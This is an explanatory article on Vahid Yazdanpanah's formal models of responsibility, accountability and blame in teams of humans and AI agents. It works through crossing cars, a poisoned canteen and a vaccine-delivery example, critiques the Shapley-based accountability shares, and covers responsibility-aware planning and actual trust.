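# Vahid Yazdanpanah's work on accountability and responsibility in teams of humans and AI agents

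## What it means for an agent or a team to be responsible

Vahid Yazdanpanah is a computer scientist who studies responsibility in multiagent systems, where several people, robots or programs each choose their own actions and the outcome depends on all of them. Two driverless cars at a crossing form such a system, and so does a rescue team of humans and drones. If the cars collide, the old legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* (whoever acts through another acts himself) is not enough to establish that the owners are responsible, because a driverless car receives no direct instructions from its owner, as Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues point out in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (2021). They want a mathematical test that uses a description of what each agent could do, what it knew, and which tasks and rules applied to it to determine which agents or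 groups are responsible, and in which sense of the word.

Yazdanpanah is a Lecturer (assistant professor) in Southampton's Agents, Interaction and Complexity research group and a visiting lecturer at the University of Twente, where he took his PhD, according to the University of Southampton's *Dr Vahid Yazdanpanah*. His main co-authors on responsibility are Enrico Gerding, Sebastian Stein and Timothy Norman at Southampton, and Mehdi Dastani of Utrecht University, who supervised his master's degree. Three grants supported the 2021 paper. The first was for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, which Southampton led with King's College London and the University of Nottingham to develop best practice for designing, regulating and operating autonomous systems. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, put £33 million into the wider programme, with £12 million for the Hub, according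 to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The Hub ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*. The second grant, AutoTrust, concerned connected vehicles and the people who use them. The third was a five-year, £1.4 million Turing AI fellowship awarded to Stein for work on "citizen-centric" AI, which gives people an active part in decisions, according to the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* (2020).

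The central idea predates the 2021 paper. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defined responsibility as having been able to prevent an outcome, given what one knew, and listed accountability among the notions to study next.

### Four forms of responsibility

In their 2021 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues start from the idea in moral philosophy that responsibility is a relation between an agent or group and an outcome, task or norm. They then distinguish four forms of this relation.

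Plain responsibility depends on ability and can be forward-looking or backward-looking. A group has forward-looking responsibility for an outcome if it can bring the outcome about. It has backward-looking responsibility if the outcome has occurred and the group could have prevented it. The group is blameworthy if it also knew how to prevent the outcome. An agent or team is accountable when someone gave it a task and it was able to deliver but did not. It is sanctionable when it is blameworthy for breaking an established norm that carries a penalty.

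| | Ability | Knowledge | Task | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | yes | | | |
| Blameworthiness | yes | yes | | |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | |
| Sanctionability | yes | yes | | yes |

Every row includes ability, so nobody is responsible in any of these senses for something they could not have changed. Neither accountability nor sanctionability implies the other. A courier who misses a deadline may be accountable without having broken any norm, and a driver may be sanctionable for breaking a norm that had nothing to do with a task.

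Papers define these terms differently. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, call a coalition blamable if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. In Yazdanpanah's later terminology, these conditions define only backward-looking responsibility. His 2019 paper had included the knowledge condition in its definition of responsibility.

### Two cars at an intersection

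In the running example, a blue car and a red car arrive at an intersection on crossing roads. *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings*, a short companion paper by Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, specifies that there is no traffic light, so the cars have to coordinate by themselves. At each step, a car can go forward or stop. The model is a concurrent game structure, a map of the system's possible states in which the agents' simultaneous actions determine the next state. Five states are enough for this example.

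| State | Situation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Both cars are waiting | Both stop: q₀. Both go: q₁. Only red goes: q₂. Only blue goes: q₃. |
| q₁ | The cars have crashed | |
| q₂ | Red has crossed, blue is waiting | Blue goes: q₄. Blue stops: q₂. |
| q₃ | Blue has crossed, red is waiting | Red goes: q₄. Red stops: q₃. |
| q₄ | Both have crossed safely | |

A strategy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in each state, and a team's joint strategy consists of one strategy for each member. Alternating-time Temporal Logic, or ATL, is a language for stating what a group can guarantee with such strategies. The formula ⟨⟨blue, red⟩⟩ ◇ safe means that blue and red have a joint strategy that ensures both eventually cross safely, whatever anyone else does. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and □ means "always".

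That formula is true at q₀ because blue can go while red stops, which leads to q₃, and then red can go. The formula is false with only blue in the brackets, because red may also go if blue goes at once, causing a crash, and red may wait forever if blue waits. The same holds for red, so the pair has forward-looking responsibility for a safe passage, but neither car has it alone.

Now suppose that the cars crash. Finding who is responsible means tracing the history back, here from q₁ to q₀, and looking for groups that could have prevented the crash. The formula ⟨⟨blue⟩⟩ □ ¬crash is true at q₀ because blue could have prevented a crash by stopping at every step. Red could have done the same, so each car is responsible on its own, even though guaranteeing a safe passage would have taken both. The pair does not count as a further responsible group, because the definition admits only minimal groups,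 which would lose the power to prevent the crash if any member were removed.

Who is responsible depends on the map. If red's brakes had failed, "stop" would not have been among its actions at q₀, and red would not be responsible. In their poster on this work, *Computational Responsibility for Trustworthy Citizen-Centric AI*, Yazdanpanah, Williams and Stein say the main limitation of their models is that the context must be specified exhaustively. They propose learning the context from data and still using formal reasoning to determine the responsibilities.

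### What the cars knew

In the paper's model, blue cannot tell q₀ from q₂, so it does not know whether red is still waiting or has already gone. Red cannot tell q₀ from q₃. Each car can only follow a uniform strategy, which is a rule that prescribes the same action in states the car cannot tell apart. "Stop in both q₀ and q₂" is a uniform strategy for blue, and it prevents the crash. Red has a matching strategy. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude that both cars are blameworthy as well as responsible.

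This is slightly at odds with an earlier passage of the same paper, in which red misjudges blue's speed and does not realise that going forward will lead to a crash, so it is responsible but perhaps not blameworthy. In the five-state model, red does not need to estimate blue's speed, because stopping is safe whatever that speed is. Ignorance could excuse red only if the model contained two situations that look the same to red but require different actions, for example if stopping in one of them got red hit from behind.

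Limited knowledge has a larger effect on the safe passage, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. If blue goes first, red must stop in q₀. But red cannot distinguish q₃ from q₀, so it must also stop in q₃ and never crosses. If red goes first, blue gets stuck in q₂ for the same reason. With uniform strategies that depend only on the present state, the cars can no longer guarantee that both get across. They can guarantee it again if they remember how many steps have passed, or if one can tell the other that it has gone.

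Whether a group is responsible depends partly on how its members can communicate, which the paper discusses in general terms. The members may all know that a strategy works and know that the others know it. Each may know it without being sure that the others do. Or they may be able to work it out only by pooling what they know. This last case, called distributed knowledge, seems a fair standard for cars from one manufacturer that can share data, but it would be unfair for cars with incompatible systems. In 2021, it was still an open problem which standard of group knowledge to use in which setting.

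Having a uniform strategy to avoid something is also different from knowing how to avoid it. Divband Soorati, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems*, describe an agent at an unmarked fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. Suppose the left road is the good one. "Go left" is a uniform strategy, and it would have worked. The 2019 definition tests a strategy only from the state the agent was actually in, so by that definition an agent who goes right and dies was able to avoid death and is responsible for it. Few people would say the agent knew how to avoid it. A definition of blameworthiness that matches the word's ordinary meaning would require the strategy to work from every state the agent considered possible.

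### A delivery and a pedestrian

So far, neither car is accountable for the crash, because nobody gave either car the task of avoiding it. Neither is sanctionable, because the example includes no norm against crashing. A second version adds a green car and two pedestrians, Alice and Bob.

Suppose an agent called Green has to deliver goods by a deadline. If Green misses the deadline when it could have met it, Green is accountable. Which agent is accountable for a failure can depend on how the tasks were allocated beforehand. An agent that delegates a task may still be accountable for choosing an unsuitable delegate, while the delegate is accountable for the failure itself.

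Here, "could have met it" means being able to guarantee it whatever the others do. If blue was in a position to block the road all afternoon, green could not guarantee the delivery, so green is not accountable even if the road stayed clear and green never set off. One remedy is to replace guarantees with probabilities. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026), which two of Yazdanpanah's 2019 co-authors helped write, moves in that direction with a logic that combines strategic power, knowledge and time with probability.

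Suppose a norm requires cars to avoid hitting pedestrians and sets a penalty of $100,000. If blue hits Alice, it is sanctionable only if it was able to comply. Now suppose green hits Alice, and blue drives through without touching her but would have hit her if green had not done so first. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold that blue and green are sanctionable as a group. If green alone had stopped, Alice would still have been in danger from blue, so only the two together could have kept her safe.

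The two additions can also conflict. Blue may have to collect a passenger on the far side of the intersection by a certain time, and waiting for Alice may make it late. A penalty for hitting pedestrians then keeps Blue from putting the pickup ahead of Alice's safety. An agent that could anticipate both kinds of responsibility could take them into account before it moves.

### The responsibility void and the poisoned canteen

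If blue and green are sanctionable as a group, nothing above determines how much of the $100,000 each should pay. Cases like this, where a group is responsible but the extent of each member's responsibility is unclear, are called responsibility voids.

A puzzle about causation, which the poster credits to McLaughlin in 1925, shows how such a void can arise. A traveller about to cross a desert has two enemies. During the night, the first poisons the water in the traveller's canteen. The second then empties the canteen before the traveller leaves, and the traveller dies of thirst.

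Under a simple legal test for causation, a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that act. If one enemy poisons a traveller's water and another then empties the flask, the traveller would still have died of thirst without the poisoning, and would have died of poison without the emptying. Neither act counts as a cause under this test, although the two enemies clearly killed the traveller between them.

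In the 2019 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues instead look for the group that could have prevented the death. The first enemy could not have prevented it alone, because the second might still have emptied the canteen. The second could not either, because the water was already deadly. Together they could have prevented it by leaving the canteen alone, so the pair is the minimal responsible group. Yazdanpanah and colleagues give each enemy a share of one half using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among players by their average marginal contribution. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) applies the same rule to a different notion of group blame.

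Causal models give a different answer, according to the 2019 paper. The second enemy bears all the causal responsibility because he emptied the canteen, and the traveller died of thirst as a result. The first enemy may still deserve full blame if he was certain that the traveller would drink the poison, because blame in these models depends on what an agent believed his actions would cause.

Equal shares look reasonable for the story as told. The paper does not apply the same definition to the two other ways the traveller can die, but doing so would be useful.

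| What the enemies did | Who could have prevented the death | Shares (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| First poisons, second empties | Only the pair | ½, ½ |
| First poisons, second does nothing | Only the pair | ½, ½ |
| First does nothing, second empties | The second alone | 0, 1 |

In the middle row, the second enemy never touches the canteen but still receives half of the responsibility, because he could have emptied it, so the first enemy could not have guaranteed the traveller's survival by himself. The order of moves matters in the last row, because once the first enemy has held back, the outcome depends entirely on the second. The definition depends on what agents were able to do at each point in the history, and what they did counts only through the states it led to. This is a serious weakness if the shares are to guide punishment. It also affects blue at the crossing, which would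 belong to the sanctionable group even if it had been about to brake for Alice.

A rival notion from the philosophical literature avoids this result. Divband Soorati and colleagues contrast responsibility for what one could have prevented with "seeing to" an event, which means taking an action that guaranteed it. Each enemy guaranteed the death whatever the other did, one by poisoning the water and the other by emptying the canteen. Both are then individually responsible, there is no void, and a second enemy who does nothing is not responsible. But this notion works badly for the crash. Neither car guaranteed a crash by going forward, since the other could still have stopped, so neither is individually responsible. Failed tasks often resemble the crash. When any of several agents could have delivered and none did, no single omission guaranteed the failure, so none of them would be individually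 responsible under this notion.

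## How the method finds an accountable team and divides accountability

*Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* presents a method for determining who is accountable for a failed task. Yazdanpanah wrote the paper with Stein, Gerding and Nicholas Jennings, then at Imperial College London, and it appeared at an AI safety workshop in August 2021. The method starts from the record of which teams had the task. It first finds the accountable teams, then gives every agent a degree of accountability, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its share.

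### A vaccination project

The paper's example is a project that needs six units of vaccine, each enough for 1,000 patients. Three delivery agents, a₁, a₂ and a₃, can bring five, three and two units. Three injection specialists, a₄, a₅ and a₆, can inject one, five and five.

No delivery agent can bring six units alone. Agent a₁ can do so with either a₂ or a₃, but a₂ and a₃ together can bring only five. An organiser who wants a backup can give the delivery task to both {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃}. A task's degree of resilience is the number of distinct teams that have it, which is 2 here.

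### When a team is accountable

Suppose the deadline passes and the vaccine has not arrived. A team is weakly accountable if it meets three conditions:

1. The task is unfulfilled in the present state.
2. The team was due to deliver it by this state.
3. The team received the task at some point in the history and, at that point or later, had a strategy to deliver it on time.

A weakly accountable team is accountable if no smaller team inside it is also weakly accountable.

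Both delivery teams qualify. As at the crossing, a team has a strategy if it can guarantee the result. The formula ⟨⟨a₁, a₃⟩⟩ ◯ delivered, where ◯ means "in the next state", is true at the start because a₁ and a₃ can both choose to deliver, and nobody else can stop their seven units from arriving. If a team with such a guarantee fails, at least one member must have departed from the plan, but the definition does not depend on which one.

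Accountability also depends on when the organiser allocates each task. Suppose the organiser gives the delivery to {a₁, a₃} at the start and plans to give the injections to {a₄, a₅} once the vaccine arrives. If it never arrives, a₁ and a₃ are accountable for the delivery, and nobody is accountable for the missing injections because nobody had received that task. If the organiser instead gives both tasks to all six agents at the start, Yazdanpanah and colleagues call the whole group weakly accountable for both failures.

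The group of six is also accountable in the full sense under this definition, which compares a team only with smaller teams that had the task themselves. No smaller team had the task here, so the three injection specialists share accountability for a delivery they had no means of making. This defeats the purpose of the minimality condition, which is to isolate a team's core members. One repair would be to remove members the team did not need, whether or not the remaining members had the task as a separate team. That would leave {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃}.

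A bad allocation can also leave nobody accountable. If the organiser sends only a₂ and a₃, who cannot carry six units, the delivery fails but neither of them is accountable, and neither is the organiser, who is not an agent in the model.

### Searching the history

Algorithm 1 carries out the search. Its inputs are the model, the task, the history up to the present state and the teams that were due to fulfil the task. If the task is unfulfilled, the algorithm goes back through the history one state at a time for each team. At each state, it uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a model, to determine whether the team could have guaranteed the task from there. The algorithm adds the team to the list if it could have done so from at least one state.

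The running time is at most proportional to

history length × degree of resilience × model size × formula length.

The first two factors multiply to give the number of checks, so a history of ten steps and three teams would need 30. The other two determine how long one check takes, because Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) showed in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that this time is linear in the size of the model and the length of the formula.

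This is less favourable than it looks, because model size here means the number of transitions between states. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* points out that this number can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the vaccine model, each of the six agents has two actions in every state, so each state has 2⁶ = 64 joint actions. With twenty such agents, each state would have more than a million.

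Algorithm 1 also departs from the definition by ignoring the point of allocation, so it counts abilities that a team had only before it received the task. Suppose a₂'s van works on Monday and breaks down on Tuesday, the organiser gives the delivery to {a₁, a₂} on Wednesday, and the deadline passes on Thursday. The team is not accountable under the definition, but the algorithm searches back to Monday, finds that the team could have delivered then, and lists the team as accountable. Stopping the search at the allocation would fix this.

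The other departure is that Algorithm 1 returns weakly accountable teams, which the sharing step then treats as accountable. If the organiser gives the delivery to {a₁, a₂} and to {a₁, a₂, a₃}, only the pair is accountable by the definition, so a₃'s share should be zero. Without a filter, the sharing step counts both teams and gives a₃ one sixth. Comparing the teams in pairs and discarding any that contains another would fix this with little extra computation.

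### Dividing accountability

Algorithm 2 writes one rule for each accountable team. If there are k teams, each rule assigns the value 1/k to its team, and the members split that value equally. An agent's degree of accountability is the sum of its shares from all its teams.

The teams {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃} each get ½, and each member gets ¼ per team. a₁ belongs to both teams, so its degree is ½, while a₂ and a₃ have ¼ each. a₂ can carry more than a₃, but this doesn't affect their degrees because either agent only has to supply the one unit that a₁ cannot.

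Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that these degrees are the Shapley values of a game in which a group of agents has a value of ½ for each accountable team it contains. An agent's Shapley value can be calculated directly by adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the value that agent adds when it joins.

| Order of arrival | a₁ adds | a₂ adds | a₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
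| a₁, a₂, a₃ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| a₁, a₃, a₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| a₂, a₁, a₃ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| a₂, a₃, a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, a₁, a₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| a₃, a₂, a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

In the top row, a₁ adds nothing because it is alone. Then a₂ completes one team, and a₃ completes the other. The averages match the degrees.

Three agents can be ordered in six ways, and ten agents in 3,628,800. Working with groups instead of orderings reduces the number of cases, but the number of groups still doubles with every added agent. The rules remove the need to list either. They form a marginal contribution net, a format that Ieong and Shoham (2005) introduced in *Marginal Contribution Nets*. It describes a game as a list of rules, each adding a fixed value to any group that contains certain agents.

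Each rule can be treated as a separate small game. Its value appears only when all its members are present, so the members are interchangeable and must receive equal shares. The Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so adding up an agent's shares gives its Shapley value without going through any orderings. This takes time linear in the length of the list. Ieong and Shoham also allow rules that a particular agent's presence can block, which need a more complicated formula, but Algorithm 2 never produces such rules.

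### A different game from the 2019 paper

In their 2019 paper on responsibility, Yazdanpanah and colleagues also used Shapley values as the shares, but they gave a group the value 1 if it contained at least one responsible group and 0 otherwise, so a second capable team adds nothing. For the two delivery teams, this gives a₁ two thirds and the others one sixth each, because a₁ completes the first capable team in four of the six orders in which the agents can join.

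The 2021 method is fast because it uses a game that is easier to solve, so it is not a faster way of computing the 2019 shares. When only minimal teams count, its formula is the same as the Deegan–Packel index, a measure of voting power. Freixas and Pons describe that index as assuming that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all are equally likely, and that their members share the benefits equally.

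A drawback of the change is that more capable agents can get smaller shares. In the 2019 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues had observed with approval that more powerful agents carried more responsibility in their example. Suppose a task needs five units, five agents can carry 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the organiser gives the task to every team that can do it without a spare member. There are five such teams. The agent that can carry two units belongs to a team of two and a team of four, so its degree is 0.15. Each agent that can carry only one unit belongs to two teams of three and the team of four, so its degree is about 0.18. In the all-or-nothing game, the two-unit agent cannot get a smaller share than a one-unit agent, because replacing a one-unit agent with the two-unit agent never makes a team less capable.

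The 2021 paper also misstates symmetry in its list of fairness properties. As printed, the property requires two agents to have equal degrees if every accountable team that contains one of them also contains the other. Every team that contains a₂ contains a₁, so their degrees should be equal, but the paper gives a₂ ¼ and a₁ ½. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the condition on membership makes the property true, since it then covers only agents that belong to exactly the same teams. Neither wording covers a₂ and a₃, which belong to different teams, although the paper presents their equal shares as an example of symmetry. The 2019 version does cover them, because it gives two agents equal shares if they would add the same value to every group that contains neither of them. The 2021 degrees satisfy this version because they are Shapley values, so only the statement of the property needs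 correcting.

### Shares that ignore conduct

A more serious problem is that an agent's share depends on which teams it belongs to, not on whether it did its part. Suppose a₁ brings its five units while a₂ and a₃ bring nothing. The delivery is one unit short, and a₁ is accountable for half of the failure. If a₁ brings nothing and the others bring all they can, the delivery is again one unit short, and the shares are the same.

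How much this matters depends on what the degree is used for. If being accountable means having to explain what happened, it is reasonable to start with a₁, which was in both teams and can answer that it did its part. An organiser can also see from the degree that the plan relied heavily on a₁.

But Yazdanpanah and colleagues want to use the degrees to justify sanctions, and it would be hard to justify fining a₁ for its partners' inaction. In the abstract of a talk on the same work, *Task-Oriented Accountability in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021) add that engineers can use the degrees to trace a failure to AI components and decide which faulty ones to fix first. If a₁ had done its part and the others had not, an engineer using the degrees this way would start with a₁, even though it was the only component that worked.

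The model also treats humans and machines alike, as agents with a set of available actions. A nurse at the end of a double shift counts as able to inject five units if "inject" is among her actions. The paper's evidence consists of proofs and the vaccine example, with no experiment, so it doesn't show how fast the method runs on a realistic team or whether people in mixed teams would find the shares fair.

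### What the team knew

The method assumes perfect information, meaning that every agent always knows the current state. This conflicts with Yazdanpanah and colleagues' account of the four forms of responsibility, published the same year, which makes knowledge a condition of accountability.

Suppose the vaccine is in one of two depots, the drivers do not know which, and they have time to visit only one. In each case, some strategy sends them to the right depot, so the team is accountable under the method if it fails to deliver the vaccine. If the test were stricter and required a uniform strategy, which would have to send them to the same depot in both cases, the team could not have guaranteed the delivery and would not be accountable.

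Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply that the sharing step works with any test that identifies the teams, including the 2019 test for imperfect information. This is correct, since Algorithm 2 needs only a list of teams, though the 2019 test would also have to account for who had the task. But finding the teams becomes much harder. They proved in 2019 that checking whether a single group is responsible under imperfect information is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. A program could do this check efficiently if it could call a solver for NP-complete problems, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving those.

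Combining the two papers also changes the shares, as the main example from 2019 shows. Four leaders, N, E, W and S, visit a king, each carrying a pill. N's and E's pills contain 1 and 3 grams of a poison, and W's and S's contain 3 and 5 grams of a second substance. Each substance neutralises the other gram for gram, and four grams of either is fatal. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S. All four put their pills in the wine, and the king dies. Given what the leaders knew, the minimal groups that could have saved him are {N, S}, {E, S}, {W, S} and {N, E, W}. The 2019 game gives S half of the responsibility and the others one sixth each. Algorithm 2, applied to the same four groups, gives S three eighths and the others five twenty-fourths each.

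### A method that takes account of what agents did

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value, but each agent's share depends on the strategies the agents followed. The value of a group is the probability of the bad outcome if its members keep to their actual strategies and everyone else does whatever makes that outcome least likely.

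In their example, two cars approach a junction in the snow. If they brake, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops, so even if both brake, the probability of a crash is 0.12.

Suppose neither brakes, which makes a crash certain. If only the first car's choice is held fixed, the second can brake, and the probability falls to 0.6. With only the second car's choice fixed, it falls to 0.2. The first car's share is the average of what its choice adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

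½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

The second car's share is 0.24. The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If both cars brake, both shares are 0, even if they slide into each other. If only the first car brakes, its share is 0 and the second car's is 0.08.

Neither paper applies this formula to the vaccine delivery, but the calculation is short. The bad outcome is a failed delivery, and the shares are listed in the order a₁, a₂, a₃.

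| Who delivered | Units | Yazdanpanah and colleagues | Mu and Najib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | ½, ¼, ¼ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Only a₁ | 5 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, ½, ½ |
| Only a₂ and a₃ | 5 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0 |

The counterfactual shares assign nothing to an agent that did its part, but they are harder to obtain. Calculating them requires each agent's strategy, including the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, and a log of one failure may show only what the agent did that time. The calculation must also consider every subset of the agents, a step that the rules in the 2021 method avoid.

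In the snow, the shares add up to the increase in the probability of a crash above the unavoidable 0.12. When only the second car fails to brake, its share is the whole increase, 0.08. Anyone dividing a fixed penalty would therefore have to rescale the shares first.

Mu and Najib do not model tasks either. If a driver with an empty van could have brought all six units but nobody had asked him to, he would still receive a share for doing nothing. One could combine the two methods by first finding the accountable teams, using the 2021 definition, and then dividing accountability only among their members according to what they did. This would exclude the driver, and small teams would have few subsets to go through.

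## Designing agents and teams that reason about responsibility in advance

An agent that can work out who would be accountable for a failure can use the answer when deciding how to act. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues proposed building such agents in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021) and expanded the proposal in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (2022). Both are position papers, with examples but no algorithms or experiments.

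### Responsibility as a cost

An ordinary planning agent scores each action by how well it serves the agent's goals. A responsibility-aware agent also has a second-level unit that adjusts these scores after estimating how responsible the agent would be for each possible consequence and what sanction might follow. Yazdanpanah and colleagues expect this to make agents more prudent. For example, a driverless car might avoid a risky shortcut or gather more information before taking it.

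The papers give no formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a delivery car scores a fast route at 10 and a safe, slow route at 7. The fast route carries a 5% risk of an injury. The sanction for that injury is 200 points, and the car would bear half the responsibility. The expected sanction is therefore 0.05 × ½ × 200 = 5. This lowers the fast route's score from 10 to 5, so the car takes the slow route.

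If four agents shared the responsibility equally, the car's expected sanction would be only 2.5. The fast route would then score 7.5, and the car would take it, although the injury would be just as likely and serious. Agents in a large group could therefore accept risks that each would refuse alone. Sanctioning every agent for the whole injury would prevent this, but the four sanctions would total 800 points for a harm valued at 200.

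To guide an agent's decisions, the unit also needs to calculate the agent's share in a way that depends on what the agent does. In the vaccine project, suppose a₁ expects a₂ and a₃ to bring nothing, so the delivery will fail anyway. Its degree of accountability is ½ whether or not it brings its five units, so if the trip has any downside, a₁ does better by staying at home. With the counterfactual shares of Mu and Najib, a₁ would reduce its share from ⅔ to 0 by making the trip.

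### Giving a task to several agents

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also want to use responsibility to make systems more resilient. They describe a software system of three agents in which only agent A can update a block of data. If A fails, nobody can correct the problem. Giving the task to two coordinated agents is less efficient, but one can step in for the other. In the 2022 paper, they suggest using degrees of responsibility to measure resilience, on the grounds that a system is more resilient when no agent has full responsibility.

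However, at least under the 2021 sharing rule, a partial share is not a reliable sign of resilience. It can mean that another agent could do the task, or that the agent with the share cannot do it without help.

| Teams that have the task | Degree of resilience | Shares | What one failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 1 | The task fails |
| {A} and {B} | 2 | ½, ½ | The other agent can still deliver |
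| {A, B} | 1 | ½, ½ | The task fails |
| {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃} | 2 | ½, ¼, ¼ | The task fails if a₁ fails |

The degree of resilience counts the teams, so it distinguishes the two cases with equal shares. But the vaccine delivery gets the same score as two independent agents, even though both delivery teams need a₁. An organiser should also check whether any agent belongs to every team.

Backups make it harder to settle each agent's share of accountability. If A and B could each have updated the block and neither did, the rule gives each half, but each may have had good reason to leave the job to the other. Even if they had agreed that B would act only when A reported a failure, the rule would still divide accountability equally, because it doesn't depend on such agreements. Each extra backup also lowers the expected sanction for the others, so adding backups to guard against breakdowns can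 make responsibility-aware agents less careful.

### When control passes between humans and machines

Jennings and colleagues use the term flexible autonomy for systems that sometimes act alone and sometimes act under close human guidance. In an example from Yazdanpanah and colleagues, semi-autonomous robots do some parts of a surgical operation by themselves, and surgeons control the rest. If the operation fails, it may be unclear who is responsible and to what extent.

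An action can seem safe at the time but make later failure inevitable. Suppose a robot makes a cut that rules out any successful repair, and a surgeon then takes over. Under the 2021 definition, she is not accountable if she received the task only at the handover, because by then she had no strategy to complete it. Suppose instead that she was supervising from the start and could have stopped the robot and made the cut safely herself. She is then responsible for the failure, but blameworthy only if she knew how to avoid it. If her screen showed nothing wrong, she probably did not know.

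Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose keeping a record of events and basing each agent's share of responsibility on which resources it controlled at each time. They also recommend co-active design, a method for building teams whose members can monitor, direct and predict one another, and take over one another's tasks. They consider it reasonable for a machine to lead when it can observe more than the humans, as an autopilot sometimes can. But humans can keep meaningful control only if they understand what they should take over and when.

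### Computing a responsible strategy

A responsibility-aware agent has to choose under uncertainty, often among other agents that are also weighing their responsibility. In *Responsibility-Aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) make this choice computable with a logic called PATL+R.

PATL+R builds on PATL, a version of ATL with probabilities. A PATL formula can state that a group is able to keep the probability of an outcome below some bound, whatever the others do. At Mu and Najib's snowy junction, for example, the first car can keep the risk of a crash to 0.2 by braking.

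The logic PATL+R adds operators for causal responsibility, which Mu, Najib and Oren (2024) describe in a preprint as the impact of an agent's actions or inaction on an outcome. The user specifies an outcome in the logic, and the method searches for a joint strategy that achieves it while balancing expected responsibility and reward among the agents. The strategy must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own part. To find one, the method treats the probabilities of the agents' actions as unknowns and uses a model checker that can handle them.

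Mu and Najib's 2026 paper uses the same approach with counterfactual shares. To illustrate the effect at the snowy junction, suppose each car gains 1 point of travel time by not braking and loses 5 points multiplied by its share of responsibility. Each cell gives the first car's total, then the second's.

| | Second car brakes | Second car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| **First car brakes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
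| **First car does not brake** | −1.4, 0 | −2.2, −0.2 |

The first car does better by braking, whatever the second car does. The second car then does better by not braking, because its share of 0.08 lowers its score by only 0.4 points. In equilibrium, the risk of a crash is 0.2, although it would be 0.12 if both cars braked. The second car would brake only if the multiplier were above 12.5, and the logic provides no way to choose the multiplier.

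The second car's share is small partly because its brakes work badly on snow. An owner could therefore lower the car's share by neglecting the brakes, unless the model included the earlier decision about maintenance.

Mu and Najib prove that checking formulas in their logic needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as does computing equilibria when the agents' goals are to reach or avoid certain states. The running time can still grow exponentially. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) also contains algorithms for agents that anticipate their responsibility. Its main example is a robot that looks after a plant.

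### Trust based on what an agent can do now

An organiser who checked what a team can do before giving it a task would not send a₂ and a₃ for the vaccine. Yazdanpanah's work on actual trust offers such a check, based on what an agent can deliver in the current setting. For example, a delivery vehicle may have an excellent record but not enough battery for today's trip.

Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, define it in terms of ability, knowledge and intention. An agent trusts a group to bring about a result if two conditions hold:

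1. In every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one, the group has a joint action that guarantees the result in the next step.
2. Every member of the group has publicly declared that it intends the result.

Adding a member to a trusted group can end the trust. Suppose agents 1 and 2 intend a result and agent 3 intends its opposite. Agent 1 may trust the pair but cannot trust all three together, even though the larger group is at least as capable.

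Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the definition with a sender and a receiver who communicate over a faulty channel. The sender can trust the receiver to return an acknowledgement unless the channel can block every acknowledgement. This is a toy example, and they leave tasks that take several steps to later work. They also treat declared intentions as fixed and known, so the definition does not protect against an agent that declares an intention it does not have.

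In their informal description, the trusted group must also know enough to do the task, but the formal definition does not ensure this. In the example of the two depots, if one trip counts as one step, a dispatcher who does not know where the vaccine is would, under that definition, trust a driver who can only guess. Akintunde and colleagues say that their notion of knowledge covers only knowing that a strategy exists, and they leave a stronger notion outside the paper's scope.

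### Building trust into a model step by step

Event-B is a method for designing reliable systems by starting with a simple model and adding detail in steps called refinements. The model contains events that change its state, and each event has guards, which are conditions that must hold before it can happen. The model also has invariants, which must always be true. A tool called Rodin generates the statements engineers must prove to show the model is consistent, and proves many of them automatically.

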